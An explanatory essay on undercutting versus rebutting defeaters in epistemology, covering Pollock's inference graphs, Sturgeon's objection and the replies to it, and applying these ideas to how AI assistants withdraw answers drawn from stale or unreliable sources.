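# Undercutting and rebutting evidence: how AI systems should withdraw conclusions

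## Two ways a reason for a belief can fail

Evidence can give a reason to withdraw a conclusion in two ways. Rebutting evidence is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Undercutting evidence shows only that the reason for believing the conclusion is bad, and leaves open whether the conclusion is true. The distinction belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It matters for AI systems because they draw conclusions from web pages, tools and other models, any of which can turn out to be unreliable.

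Suppose a user asks an AI assistant on Thursday whether a bridge is open. The assistant checks the road agency's status page, which lists the bridge as open, and answers that it is. The assistant might then learn that the page stopped updating on Monday. Or the page might be working normally, but a driver reports having just seen barriers across the road. In either case the assistant should be less confident in its answer, but only the driver's report is a reason to think the bridge is closed. A page that stopped updating on Monday would list the bridge as open whether or not anyone had closed it since.

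Stale pages are a common problem for such systems. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put test pages containing unguessable codes on servers they controlled and asked commercial AI search services about them. They used the server logs to tell fresh fetches from stored copies. Services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one user's question from a copy they had fetched for another user. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more, without showing the copy's age. So an assistant can work from a frozen page even when the agency's own page is live.

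### Reasons and defeaters

A reason is something that can justify belief in a conclusion. Here the reason is that the page lists the bridge as open, and the conclusion is that the bridge is open. Some reasons guarantee their conclusions, which logicians call deductive support. For example, if every bridge on the river is open and this bridge is on the river, then this bridge is open. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must also reject one of the premises.

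The status page gives weaker support, which philosophers call defeasible because it justifies the conclusion unless further information defeats it. John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, explained the difference by what a person has to give up. Someone who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white must drop that conclusion on seeing a black one, but can still believe that the earlier swans were all white. Likewise, the assistant can drop "the bridge is open" and still believe, correctly, that the page lists the bridge as open.

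Even a live page supports its conclusion only defeasibly, because time passes between the update and the question. Pollock describes a person in a courtyard who reads one clock tower, then another, and reports that the clocks agree. This person presumes that the first clock did not jump in the meantime. An assistant makes the same presumption about the bridge when it reads a page that the agency updated five minutes ago. With the frozen page, the gap is three days instead of five minutes, and how much support remains depends on how often the bridge closes. If it closes whenever the wind picks up, Monday's entry is almost no evidence of whether it is open on Thursday.

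The word "defeasible" came into philosophy from law, where the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied it in the late 1940s to claims such as that a contract exists. Offer and acceptance normally establish a contract, but fraud can void it. AI researchers rediscovered the idea around 1980 and called it nonmonotonic logic. According to Pollock, they did not know the philosophical literature.

A defeater is information that removes some or all of the justification a reason gave for a conclusion. DiPaolo (2016), in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, calls defeat categorical when the belief ends up unjustified and graded when it ends up less justified than before but still justified. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion, without being a reason to think the conclusion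 is false.

McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, gives two cases that start from the same reason. The news site Buzzfeed reports that a public official induced someone to lie under oath, and a reader believes it on that basis. If *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* independently report that the official did not do this, the reader has a rebutting defeater. If the reader instead learns that Buzzfeed relied entirely on one anonymous source with a personal stake in the matter, the reader has an undercutting defeater, and the official may still be guilty. A person in this position "loses his reason" for the belief without gaining a reason to deny it (*Defeaters in Epistemology*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

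The same evidence can both rebut and undercut. If the assistant learns that the storm that shut the bridge also cut the agency's power and froze the page, this supports "closed" and also shows that the page no longer reflects the state of the bridge. A third way to attack the argument is to show that its premise is false. The assistant might have misread the page, which listed a different bridge as open. Its premise would then be false even if the page were reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses "undermining" only for an attack on a premise.

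A user who only replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" has usually supplied no defeater. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes messages like this, which assert disagreement without adding information, from messages that bring new evidence, such as a reference note. The distinction can be unclear in practice. If the assistant knows that a person is standing at the barriers, "That's wrong" from that person is testimony, and so a rebutting defeater.

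### What an assistant can do in response

An AI system can "change its answer" in at least seven ways, and it can combine several of them. Some concern what it believes, some what it tells the user, and some what it does next. In the table, "credence" means degree of belief, expressed as a probability.

| Response | What it amounts to | When the page is frozen | When a driver reports barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
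| Lower confidence | Give "open" a lower credence | Yes, back towards the level before it read the page | Yes, possibly below that level |
| Suspend judgement | Hold neither "open" nor "closed" | Yes, unless there are other grounds | Yes, if page and driver roughly balance |
| Assert the contrary | Tell the user the bridge is closed | No | Yes, if the driver's report clearly outweighs the page |
| Retract | Acknowledge that the earlier answer is wrong or no longer supported | Yes, as no longer supported | Yes, as no longer supported or as wrong, depending on the weights |
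| Abstain | Decline to answer because the grounds do not settle the question | Yes, if no other source turns up | Yes, if the conflict persists |
| Look for a new source | Search for further evidence | Any live source will help | It needs a source good enough to decide between page and driver |
| Defer | Hand the decision to, or adopt the verdict of, another person, model or tool | To the agency's telephone line, for example | To the same line, or to someone at the bridge |

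Lowering confidence need not lead to suspended judgement. If this bridge were open on all but a few days a year, the assistant would have had good reason to expect it to be open before seeing the page, and the freeze would not weaken that reason. The assistant should then stop citing the page and tell the user that the bridge is usually open but that it has no current report. Suspending judgement is also different from abstaining, because it is a state of mind and abstaining is something said, so a model can suspend judgement and still produce a confident guess when the user demands one.

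The kind of defeater is clearest in how a retraction is worded. "I was wrong, the bridge is closed" and "I can no longer support what I told you" both withdraw the answer, but only the second fits the case of the frozen page, because a frozen page is not evidence that the bridge is closed.

### Why the kind matters when both lead to suspended judgement

Pollock describes a case in which two reasons cancel. Jones comes into a windowless room and says it is raining, then Smith comes in and says it is not. The people inside regard both as reliable, so with nothing else to go on, they should withhold belief about the weather. Similarly, if the live status page and the driver are about equally trustworthy, the assistant ends up believing neither that the bridge is open nor that it is closed, just as it would have after the freeze.

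The difference appears when more evidence arrives. Suppose the assistant finds a post from a cyclist who rode across this morning. After the freeze, the post supports "open" just as strongly as it would if the page had never existed, because nothing the assistant has learned counts against the cyclist or in favour of "closed". The post may then be enough for a limited answer, such as "open as of this morning". After the driver's report, the assistant has to weigh the same post against a more recent sighting of barriers, which is probably stronger evidence.

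In Pollock's account of argument structure, a rebutting defeater attacks a conclusion, so it bears on every defeasible argument for that conclusion. An undercutting defeater attacks only one inference, so the conclusion still stands if at least one other undefeated argument supports it. Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* makes the same point with a poll. Of 1,000 Texan voters, 87 per cent tell a pollster that they will vote Republican, and the pollster concludes that roughly 87 per cent of Texans will. The pollster then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins, which makes the poll worthless. If further sound polling gives the same figure, the pollster should believe it, while still denying that Texans' voting intentions produced the original result.

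All of this applies only to independent reasons. If a navigation app copies its closures from the status page, any reason to distrust the page's closures is also a reason to distrust the app's, and an assistant that treated the app as a second source would be counting the page twice.

The kind of defeater also helps the assistant decide what to check next. After the freeze, it can check whether the page has started updating again or consult another live source. After the driver's report, it has reason to check whether the driver was on this bridge and whether the barriers blocked the whole road or just one lane. If it turns out that the driver was on another bridge, or that the notice about the freeze concerned another page, the original reason regains its force, which philosophers call reinstatement.

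### Two opposite errors

An assistant that ignores the distinction can err in either direction. One error is to announce that the bridge is closed because the page is frozen, which treats the loss of a reason for "open" as a reason for "closed". If the frozen page had listed the bridge as closed, the same reasoning would show that the bridge is open, so the same software fault would support opposite conclusions depending on what the page displayed when it froze. The mistake is tempting partly because cautious advice can look like a belief that the bridge is closed. When nobody knows whether the bridge is open, it may be sensible to advise the user to take another route, since a needless detour wastes less time than a long drive back from the barriers. The assistant can give that advice without asserting that the bridge is closed, and a false report of a closure may spread to people other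 than the user.

The opposite error is to keep answering "open" because nobody has shown that the bridge is closed. A lack of evidence for "closed" does not make the evidence for "open" reliable again. Some respectable formal theories contain this error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Preservation, a principle from a standard theory of how to revise a set of beliefs. It requires that if the set does not contain the denial of a new claim, every belief in the set must remain after the claim is learned. Take an assistant that has never considered whether the page is live. "The page has been frozen since Monday" contradicts neither "the page lists the bridge as open" nor "the bridge is open", so Preservation would have the assistant keep both. Anyone who takes undercutting seriously has to reject the principle. Semantic inheritance networks, a formalism from 1990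 for reasoning about categories, have a similar gap, because they can represent rebutting defeaters but not a fact that undercuts an inference.

Language models show a related weakness with out-of-date memories. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly conflicts with something an assistant has stored about a user. It found that models could recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the updated belief. They were also easily misled by questions that presupposed the old information. "How long will it take me to drive over the bridge?" is a question of that type. The results suggest that noticing a defeater and acting on it are separate abilities, although the scenarios are not pure cases of undercutting, because the new information often supports a new conclusion.

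### Where the views part

Philosophers broadly accept the distinction. They disagree about how deep it goes, and three of their disagreements affect what an assistant ought to do.

One question is whether the kind of defeater matters, apart from its strength. On a probabilistic view, the freeze and the driver's report both change the credence that the assistant should give to "open", and they differ only in how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. An assistant with the right probabilities would then handle the cyclist's post correctly without labelling any defeater. Pollock instead treated undercutting as a distinct relation, an attack on an inference, that a reasoner must represent as such.

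Another question is whether a belief can be undercut only if the thinker has a view about what it is based on. Suppose the assistant took "open" from the status page, but its log wrongly credits a traffic camera. It then learns that the page is frozen. Sturgeon holds that news about an untrustworthy source undercuts a belief only if the thinker is also committed to the belief's being linked to that source. The assistant has no such commitment, so on this view its belief survives. Melis (2014), in *Understanding Undermining Defeat*, likewise argues that undercutting, which Melis calls undermining, makes a thinker reflect on how the belief arose, while rebutting need not. McGrath disagrees about beliefs that rest on inference, as the assistant's does, because the freeze breaks the link between the actual reason and the conclusion, whatever the assistant thinks its reason was. For beliefs that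 do not rest on inference, McGrath grants that Pollock's account faces a serious problem. For a designer, the dispute is partly about blame. Whoever is right, an assistant with a faulty log will not detect that its conclusion came from the frozen page and may need to be withdrawn, and the remedy is an accurate record of sources.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a credible warning about one's reasoning obliges one to withdraw the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where thin air impairs thinking and pilots get such calculations right only half the time. This is higher-order evidence, which bears on whether she has enough fuel only by bearing on whether her reasoning was sound. It differs from ordinary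 undercutting because the assistant with the frozen page can look back and see that it responded properly to the evidence it had, whereas Aisha has to doubt whether her gauges and maps ever supported her conclusion. Many philosophers hold that she should lose confidence or suspend judgement. Others hold that she should keep believing she has enough fuel, but they disagree about whether she should also accept that her evidence probably does not support that belief.

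In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) describes an AI agent that correctly infers from source code that a software library has a security hole. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually turn out to be defective, but doesn't identify a particular mistake. A designer could add a rule that deletes any conclusion the agent's self-assessment then rejects. Agolli argues against giving the self-assessment that authority automatically. The warning can be a good reason to check the finding, qualify the report or delay acting on it, even when the agent has good grounds for keeping its conclusion.

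## Undercutting as an attack on the inference

Pollock held that an undercutting defeater attacks an inference. If so, a reasoner has to keep track of its inferences. An assistant that stored its conclusions without the reasons for them could not tell which to reconsider when it learned that the status page is frozen. Pollock worked on this view from 1967 onwards, both as a philosopher and as the builder of OSCAR, an AI system that reasons defeasibly. His theory therefore includes rules exact enough for a program to follow.

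### From Hart to Pollock

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm became the first epistemologist to take the word "defeasible" from Hart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm argued that if something looks red to a person, they may presume that something red is there. The presumption fails if the person learns that all the surrounding light is red.

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, uses an example of red lighting to show that some defeaters do not rebut. An object looks red to someone who knows that red lamps are shining on it, and that such lamps can make things look red when they are not. This person would be unreasonable to infer that the object is red. The lamps are a reason to doubt that the object would look red only if it were red. They are no reason to think it is some other colour, since a red object would also look red under red lamps.

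That last clause became the definition. In Pollock and Joseph Cruz's version, as McGrath sets it out, a reason to believe Q is a mental state on the basis of which a person could become justified in believing Q. A defeater is a second mental state that, when combined with the first, leaves the person with no reason to believe Q. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that Q is false. If the person reasons from a belief that P, an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt or deny that P would not be true unless Q were true. If the person starts from an experience, such as a visual impression of red, it is a reason to doubt or deny that the person would not have the experience unless Q were true. Much of the later trouble comes from this change of wording for experiences.

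Pollock abbreviates the undercutting claim as P ⊗ Q and says more simply that, in the present circumstances, the truth of P does not guarantee the truth of Q. "Guarantee" cannot mean logical guarantee here. If it did, every defeasible reason would be undercut from the start, because none logically guarantees its conclusion. McGrath uses "guarantee" and "support" interchangeably in this context, because the defeaters at issue are reasons to deny even strong support.

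### Herbert, Simon and the swans

Pollock's main example has three arguments. An observer has seen many swans, all of them white, and infers that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that not all swans are white. Simon, whom the observer regards as very reliable, says Herbert is incompetent. Pollock draws the case as an inference graph, a diagram in which thin arrows run from premises to conclusions and thick arrows show what defeats what. The table gives the same information in words.

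| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the sightings | Swan 1 is white, swan 2 is white, and so on | All swans are white | The conclusion drawn from Herbert's word |
| From Herbert's word | Herbert denies that every swan is white; he is an ornithologist; ornithologists are reliable about birds | Some swans are not white | The conclusion drawn from the sightings |
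| From Simon's word | Simon is reliable; Simon says that Herbert is incompetent | Herbert's saying so does not, in this case, guarantee that it is so | The step from Herbert's word to its conclusion |

Simon's remark removes the observer's justification for inferring from Herbert's argument that not all swans are white, but it doesn't contradict any of the argument's three premises. Herbert is still an ornithologist, he still made the statement, and ornithologists in general may be as reliable as ever. Nor is the remark evidence that all swans are white, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

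Rebutting is symmetrical. If Herbert's word is a reason to deny that all swans are white, then the sightings are a reason to deny what Herbert says, so each of these defeasible arguments is a rebutting defeater for the other. Simon's argument, by contrast, is about whether Herbert's word is reliable. Neither the sightings nor Herbert's opinion of swans bears on that, so nothing in the graph attacks Simon's argument in return. Two people can undercut each other, but this requires a second accusation, such as Herbert replying that Simon is a liar.

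The asymmetry explains why an undercutting defeater can resolve a conflict that would otherwise be a tie. In Pollock's example, a neighbour's house was white until its owner painted it blue yesterday. Things tend to stay as they are, so its earlier colour is a reason to expect it to be white tomorrow, and its present colour is a reason to expect it to be blue. If these reasons could only rebut each other, nobody could form a view about tomorrow's colour. Pollock's solution is that the paint job undercuts the first inference, which depends on the house staying white throughout the interval. The second inference is not undercut, so the house will probably be blue. Similarly, an assistant with a record that a bridge was open on Monday and a sound report that it closed on Wednesday can conclude that the bridge will probably be closed on Thursday, because the closure undercuts the inference from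 Monday's record.

### Computing which conclusions survive

The hardest part of the theory, in Pollock's view, is to say exactly how the graph determines what someone should believe. Four principles look reasonable:

1. A conclusion is undefeated if and only if it is a starting point, such as a perceptual input, or at least one undefeated argument supports it.
2. An argument is undefeated if and only if every inference in it is undefeated.
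3. If an undefeated argument supports a defeater for some inference in an argument, that argument is defeated.
4. If no undefeated argument supports a defeater for any inference in an argument, that argument is undefeated.

In the swan case, nothing attacks the argument from Simon's word, so by the fourth principle, it is undefeated. By the third, the argument from Herbert's word is then defeated. The argument from the sightings now has no undefeated attacker, so by the fourth principle it is undefeated, and by the first, so is its conclusion. The observer should go back to believing that all swans are white. This is called reinstatement, and it occurs even though Simon has said nothing about swans. The conclusion is false, because Australia has black swans. The principles determine what the observer should believe given the arguments so far, and good arguments sometimes lead to false beliefs.

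Without Simon the method fails, because the two remaining arguments attack each other and there is no unattacked argument to start from. The contradictory weather reports from Jones and Smith have the same structure. Since the listeners should believe neither, Pollock treats both arguments as defeated, a situation he calls collective defeat. But then neither argument has an undefeated attacker, so by the fourth principle both should be undefeated. This is a contradiction, so the fourth principle must be wrong as it stands.

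Some AI researchers preferred a "credulous" reasoner, which picks one side of such a tie at random. Jon Doyle, for example, pointed out to Pollock that someone with two equally good picnic sites should just choose one. Pollock replied with the example of a doctor whose evidence is evenly split between two diseases. Both diseases might be harmless if left alone, but treating the wrong one could make the patient much worse. A reasoner that picked a diagnosis at random would treat it as established, and could not distinguish this case from the picnic. So a reasoner should first record that the evidence does not settle the diagnosis, and then decide what to do with that in mind.

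Collective defeat can also involve many arguments. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket will very probably lose. But concluding outright that each one will lose contradicts the fact that one will win. On Pollock's account, the million conclusions defeat one another, and one may believe only that each ticket is very unlikely to win. To support this, Pollock argues that a ticket is worth buying if it costs one dollar and the prize is a billion, but someone who flatly believed it would lose should refuse it at any price.

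A tie between two arguments can also leave further conclusions undecided. Suppose the live status page and the driver are equally trustworthy, and a timetable lists a bus crossing the bridge at noon. If the bridge is closed, the bus will not cross. The argument for "closed" is defeated, but the assistant should not ignore it and trust the timetable, because the argument for "open" is no stronger. Pollock therefore distinguished outright defeat, after which an argument can no longer undermine other arguments, from provisional defeat, after which it still can. Herbert's argument is defeated outright when Simon speaks. The argument for "closed" is defeated only provisionally, so the assistant should suspend judgement about the bus too.

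Pollock's later solution keeps the four principles but stops applying them one step at a time. It uses every marking of arguments as "defeated" or "undefeated" that obeys the principles and covers as much of the graph as possible. An argument counts as undefeated only if each of its steps is undefeated in every such marking. The two weather reports have two markings, one favouring Jones and the other Smith. Neither report is undefeated in both, so the listeners suspend judgement. The swan case has only one marking, which agrees with the four moves above.

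The same rule deals with arguments that defeat themselves. Suppose a status page's only notice reads "Nothing on this page is reliable". If the notice is a reason to believe what it states, it is also a reason not to infer anything from it. The inference is therefore defeated if it is marked as undefeated, but marking it as defeated removes its only defeater. Since no consistent marking can include the inference, it never counts as undefeated, though the system can still accept that the page displays the notice. Pollock notes that default logic, a popular AI formalism from 1980, cannot separate the sound starting point from the faulty inference in such cases.

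Suppose one witness says that a crash closed the bridge and that there is no wind, and another says that wind closed it and that there was no crash. The bridge is closed in every marking, but no single argument for that conclusion succeeds in all of them. By Pollock's rule, an assistant should not conclude that the bridge is closed, although both witnesses say it is. This consequence is harder to accept. Pollock knew that conclusions could have this pattern, and defended the rule by arguing that the first principle ought to be true. In later argument frameworks, whether to accept such a conclusion depends on the choice of semantics.

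A program that reasons with first-order logic, which handles statements about "all" and "some", cannot always confirm that no defeater exists. It would have to establish that the denial of its conclusion is not a theorem, and no mechanical procedure can establish this in every case where it is true. A program that waited for confirmation might wait forever. Pollock concludes that a capable reasoner must act on the conclusions it has reached so far and be ready to withdraw them, sometimes after more thought and without new evidence. So a withdrawn answer does not by itself show that a system has malfunctioned.

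The biggest gap in the theory is that the rules above treat all reasons as equally strong. If Jones is much more reliable than Smith, the listeners should believe Jones, and Pollock says that a theory must allow for this. By the time of the late chapter, he had rejected his 1995 treatment of strength but had not yet implemented its 2002 replacement. The gap matters more for undercutting than for rebutting, because under the unweighted rules an undercutting defeater that nothing attacks defeats the inference completely, however weak it is. A vague rumour about Herbert would have the same effect as proof of incompetence. A user could make an assistant that follows these rules drop any sourced answer by casting doubt on the source.

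Pollock gives a formula for one sort of gradual weakening. If a state of affairs has probability ρ of lasting from one moment to the next, then, assuming independence, the probability that it still holds after *t* moments is ½(2ρ − 1)ᵗ + ½. Suppose the bridge has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its status each hour. If the page's "open" listing is one hour old, the probability that the bridge is still open is 99 per cent; if the listing is 72 hours old, the probability is about 62 per cent. On this model, learning that the page has been frozen for three days removes most of the listing's support but not all of it, which a graph with only two labels cannot show.

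### Sturgeon's objection

Scott Sturgeon accepts that undercutting defeaters exist but denies that they work as Pollock thought. His objection starts from a version of Pollock's polling example. In the original, which Comesaña quotes in *Empirical Justification and Defeasibility*, 87 per cent of a random sample in Indianapolis intended to vote Republican, but everyone in the sample happened to earn more than $100,000 a year. This is not quite a pure case of undercutting, since someone who thinks that high earners lean Republican also has a reason to expect a lower figure in the whole city. The coin flips in Sturgeon's Texan version give no reason to expect either a higher or a lower figure.

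Sturgeon first offers a simplified version of Pollock's analysis. The pollster believed that 87 per cent of respondents said "Republican" because roughly 87 per cent of Texans will vote that way. The coin flips are a reason to deny this explanation. More generally, an undercutting defeater is a reason to deny that the conclusion's truth explains the evidence. In perception, it is a reason to deny that things look a certain way because they are that way.

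A pollster with a second, sound poll can accept both such a denial and the conclusion, so it is not obvious why the denial should defeat anything. Sturgeon's best explanation on Pollock's behalf is that nobody can rationally believe both if their only basis is the first poll and the news about the coins. Sturgeon accepts this for the sake of argument and then looks for counterexamples.

The "because" version has a simpler problem, which Pollock's own wording avoids. Dark clouds are a good reason to expect rain, but they are not there because it is going to rain. On the "because" analysis, anyone who understood this would have an undercutting defeater for every forecast of rain based on dark clouds. Pollock requires only that the clouds would not be there unless rain were coming, which can be true regardless of which causes the other. Sturgeon recognises that these two formulas and "P guarantees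 Q" all differ, but argues that similar counterexamples affect all three.

One of these targets Pollock's own wording. A worker sorts objects on a conveyor belt into two varieties. She believes she does it by sight, but she does it entirely by smell. Someone she trusts tells her, wrongly, that her nose is blocked and that she is hallucinating smells at random. She now has a reason to deny that the object in front of her would not have smelled as it did unless it were of the first variety. By Pollock's definition, that should undercut her belief about the object. Sturgeon thinks it does not, and that she may rationally keep that belief, because she has no idea that she relies on smell.

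In Sturgeon's better-known example, a person tastes milk to check whether it has gone off, without realising that the verdict depends largely on smell. McGrath objects that the taster also relies on taste, which nothing casts doubt on, so the taster could still reason that the whole experience would not have occurred unless the milk were fine. McGrath repairs the case by making the verdict depend on smell alone, which gives it the same structure as the conveyor belt case.

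A further example is meant to show that undercutting can occur without any reason of the kind Pollock requires. Before opening her eyes, someone assumes that the way things look to her will not result from how they are. She then sees something red and believes that it is red. Sturgeon says she shouldn't believe this, even though she had no reason for her assumption. McGrath reports that Albert Casullo has criticised this case convincingly. At the least, it is weaker than the others, because it works only if a groundless assumption can take away the justification that her eyesight provides.

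### The burglar

Sturgeon's positive proposal comes from an unpublished thought experiment by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. A burglar wants to break into a house without getting caught, and plans to look for an alarm first. Before looking, the burglar thinks a break-in very unlikely if there is an alarm and very likely if there is none. The burglar then looks, seems to see an alarm, and becomes confident that there is one. The burglar should now think a break-in equally unlikely whether or not there is an alarm, because the alarm could affect the decision only through the look, and the look has already happened. David Lewis, replying to Edgington, wrote that the alarm's influence was by then "over and done with".

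The burglar would not make this adjustment if he had only become more confident that there was an alarm. He also has to register that he has looked and what he seemed to see. Sturgeon infers that people who learn something by looking routinely form a second commitment, that their new belief came from looking. Philosophers overlooked the role of this commitment in undercutting because people form it so regularly. On Sturgeon's proposal, believing that a source is untrustworthy about some question undercuts a person's answer to that question if and only if the person is also committed to a strong link between the answer and the source. It makes no difference whether the answer really came from the source. Rebutting defeaters don't require a further commitment of this kind, so the two kinds of defeater work in fundamentally different ways.

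The burglar case supports less than this. To make the two judgements equal, the burglar needs to know how the house looked to him, since that determines his decision. He doesn't obviously need a view about what his belief in the alarm rests on. Even if people normally have such views, it does not follow that undercutting depends on them. To show that it does, Sturgeon has to rely on the cases of the conveyor-belt worker and the milk taster.

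### The replies

Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects the claim that undercutting and rebutting work differently. In a passage that McGrath quotes, Casullo imagines that one source justifies someone in believing P and another justifies the same person, to the same degree, in believing that P is false. Sturgeon has to say that this tie defeats the first belief even if the person doesn't believe that the two degrees are equal, because on his view rebutting defeaters work alone. Casullo then sees no reason why the facts alone should be enough for rebutting but not for undercutting.

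This argument from parity shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't explain what happens in the conveyor belt case. McGrath explains more by distinguishing beliefs that rest on other beliefs from beliefs that rest directly on experience. The pollster's belief about the vote rests on her beliefs about the answers. Once she knows about the coins, she should not infer the voting figure from the answers, because she has reason to doubt that they support it. It is incoherent to think "P, so Q, but P does not support Q", wherever the thinker believes her beliefs come from. If the pollster wrongly believes that she got the 87 per cent from some other evidence, McGrath holds that her inference is still inappropriate, because she is answerable for the basis she actually has.

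The worker forms her belief from an experience of smell, without first believing anything about the experience. The warning about her nose entitles her to conclude only that if she is relying on smell, her belief is probably unreliable. She can conclude nothing about the belief itself until she accepts that she is relying on smell. McGrath therefore agrees with Sturgeon about these cases but classifies what Sturgeon calls undercutting as higher-order defeat, which is a reason to think that one's belief has an unreliable basis. Higher-order defeat can occur even when the supposed basis is not the real one, whereas undercutting in Pollock's sense attacks the real basis.

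Comesaña also agrees with Sturgeon about perception and applies the point to the red lamps. If someone believes that a wall is red but has no view about whether she learned this by sight, the news about the lamps has no bearing on her belief. In a more natural example, you remember that there is a beetle in a box, but not whether you saw it or felt it. If you then learn that you did not see it, you should conclude that you must have felt it and keep believing that the beetle is there.

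The red lamps were Pollock's own example, so this is a real concession. McGrath tries to limit it by asking how people explain such defeat. Someone who declines to call a vegetable an eggplant because there are convincing fakes around would naturally say that it could easily be a fake, without mentioning her own mind. McGrath takes this as a reason to think that such judgements are inferences from "this looks like an eggplant" to "this is an eggplant". Fakes and strange lighting would then both undercut in Pollock's way. McGrath leaves open the worry that this makes perception too intellectual. The suggestion is easier to accept for testimony, where a speaker's insincerity is a reason not to infer that something is so from the speaker's saying it.

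Melis agrees with Sturgeon on the main point but weakens the requirement. In an example from *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification* (Melis 2016), Adam tells someone that Paul McCartney was the drummer of the Beatles, and the listener concludes that McCartney played in the band. Lauren then says that Adam knows little about pop music. Her remark has an effect only if the listener is committed to having relied on Adam, since a poor opinion of Adam does not affect what one learned from somebody else. A rebutting defeater would work whatever the source of the belief. The listener's commitment need not be a conscious belief. Someone who reads the time from a watch is committed to the watch being reliable, but might notice this only when asked to defend their belief about the time.

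People who are wrong about the sources of their beliefs test this view. Melis says that, for them, the commitment about the real source belongs to an idealised version of the person, who differs only in making no mistake about where the belief came from. The warning then defeats the worker's justification in the sense that does not require her to be aware of what justifies her, but in the sense that does, she had no such justification to defeat. This division is sensible, but it gives up most of Sturgeon's thesis. Every belief has some source, and an idealised believer will always know what it is, so the required commitment is always available. It is then hard to see what difference from Pollock's view remains.

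Melis still holds that creatures incapable of reflection can suffer rebutting but not undercutting, which fits poorly with the idea of commitments that a thinker need not be aware of. Hofmann's *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat* takes the opposite view about reasons in general, arguing that small children and some animals can respond to them without the concept of belief, and that undercutting gives no good argument to the contrary. Hofmann also separates three kinds of defeater that the debate tends to conflate: evidence that a supposed reason is not a sufficient reason, evidence that the person did not properly base the belief on the reason, and evidence that the person never had the reason at all. The frozen page is an example of the first kind. The other two are more clearly about the thinker, and a view like Sturgeon's suits them better.

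A warning can also come before the belief. If Lauren says that Adam is a compulsive liar before the listener has taken in what Adam said, the listener has no belief yet whose origin she could call into question. Melis admits that his 2014 account could not handle this case. The revised account replaces the commitment about how the belief arose with one about what supports the claim. Pollock's graph needs no revision, because a defeater aimed at an inference blocks that inference whether or not anyone has drawn it. AI assistants often receive the warning first, such as when their instructions include a warning about a website they have not yet opened.

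In *Dualism about undercutting defeat*, Tiozzo (2024) argues that both sides are partly right because a belief can fail to be rational in two ways. It can be a poor response to the person's reasons, or it can be incoherent with the person's other attitudes. Tiozzo proposes a kind of undercutting defeater for each failing, and argues that whether a commitment about sources is needed depends on the kind of defeater. The assistant that took "open" from the frozen page, but whose log lists a traffic camera as the source, is again an example. Its reason for "open" is now bad, but its beliefs are coherent with one another. Tiozzo's distinction describes this case well but does not establish which failing matters more. For an assistant whose users rely on its answers, the bad reason is surely more serious.

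### What survives of Pollock's account

Sturgeon's objection damages Pollock's definition, mainly the clause about experiences. The conveyor-belt case shows that someone can meet Pollock's condition and still have no reason, from her own point of view, to change her mind. The objection does not affect the calculation of defeat statuses. Pollock says explicitly that the method does not depend on the exact nature of the defeat relations, so a program can use the graph even if no formula for P ⊗ Q is quite right.

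Pollock's view holds for beliefs that rest on inference. When an assistant reads that the page lists the bridge as open and concludes that the bridge is open, it is making an inference from a premise, and the freeze is a reason not to make it. The freeze defeats the inference even if the assistant has no belief about its own sources, although without a record of them it may fail to notice the defeat.

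Sturgeon's view fits better when a language model answers from its training. The model usually has no record of which documents taught it a fact, like the person who remembers the beetle but not how she found out about it. If a user says that a certain encyclopedia is full of errors, the model's reasoning may contain no premise about the encyclopedia for this claim to attack. How much the claim should lower the model's confidence then depends on how likely it is that the answer came from the encyclopedia. Sturgeon allows for this, since the commitment he requires can be that a belief is likely to rest on the source. But neither his proposal nor Pollock's two labels determine how much confidence the model should lose for a given likelihood.

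## Argument frameworks that compute which conclusions survive

If an assistant records what each conclusion rests on, a program can compute which conclusions to withdraw when something in the record fails. AI researchers have built such programs since the 1970s. In several recent systems, a language model writes the record and a separate program computes which conclusions to withdraw. Many records don't distinguish undercutting from rebutting evidence, so a program using them can't treat the two differently.

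### Retractions that spread

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 kept track of beliefs for a separate problem-solving program. It labelled each belief "in" or "out" and stored one or more justifications for it. Each justification had two lists of other beliefs and was valid if everything on the first list was in and everything on the second was out. A belief was in if at least one of its justifications was valid.

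In the bridge example, the justification for "the bridge is open" would have "the page lists the bridge as open" on its first list and "the page is frozen" on its second. As long as the assistant has no reason to think the page is frozen, the justification is valid. When the assistant learns that the page is frozen, "the bridge is open" goes out, and so does any belief that rested on it alone, such as "the drive to the airport takes 25 minutes". If a cyclist's post also justifies "the bridge is open", both beliefs stay in. "The bridge is closed" never comes in, because nothing justifies it.

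The second list therefore handles undercutting well, but conflicts between reasons were harder. If a driver's report justified "the bridge is closed", Doyle's system would detect a contradiction, trace it back to the assumptions behind it and give one of them up. It did this by creating a justification for something on that assumption's second list. Here it might conclude that the page is frozen merely because a driver's report contradicted it. The report is a reason to think the page is wrong about the bridge, but the page could be wrong for many reasons other than being frozen.

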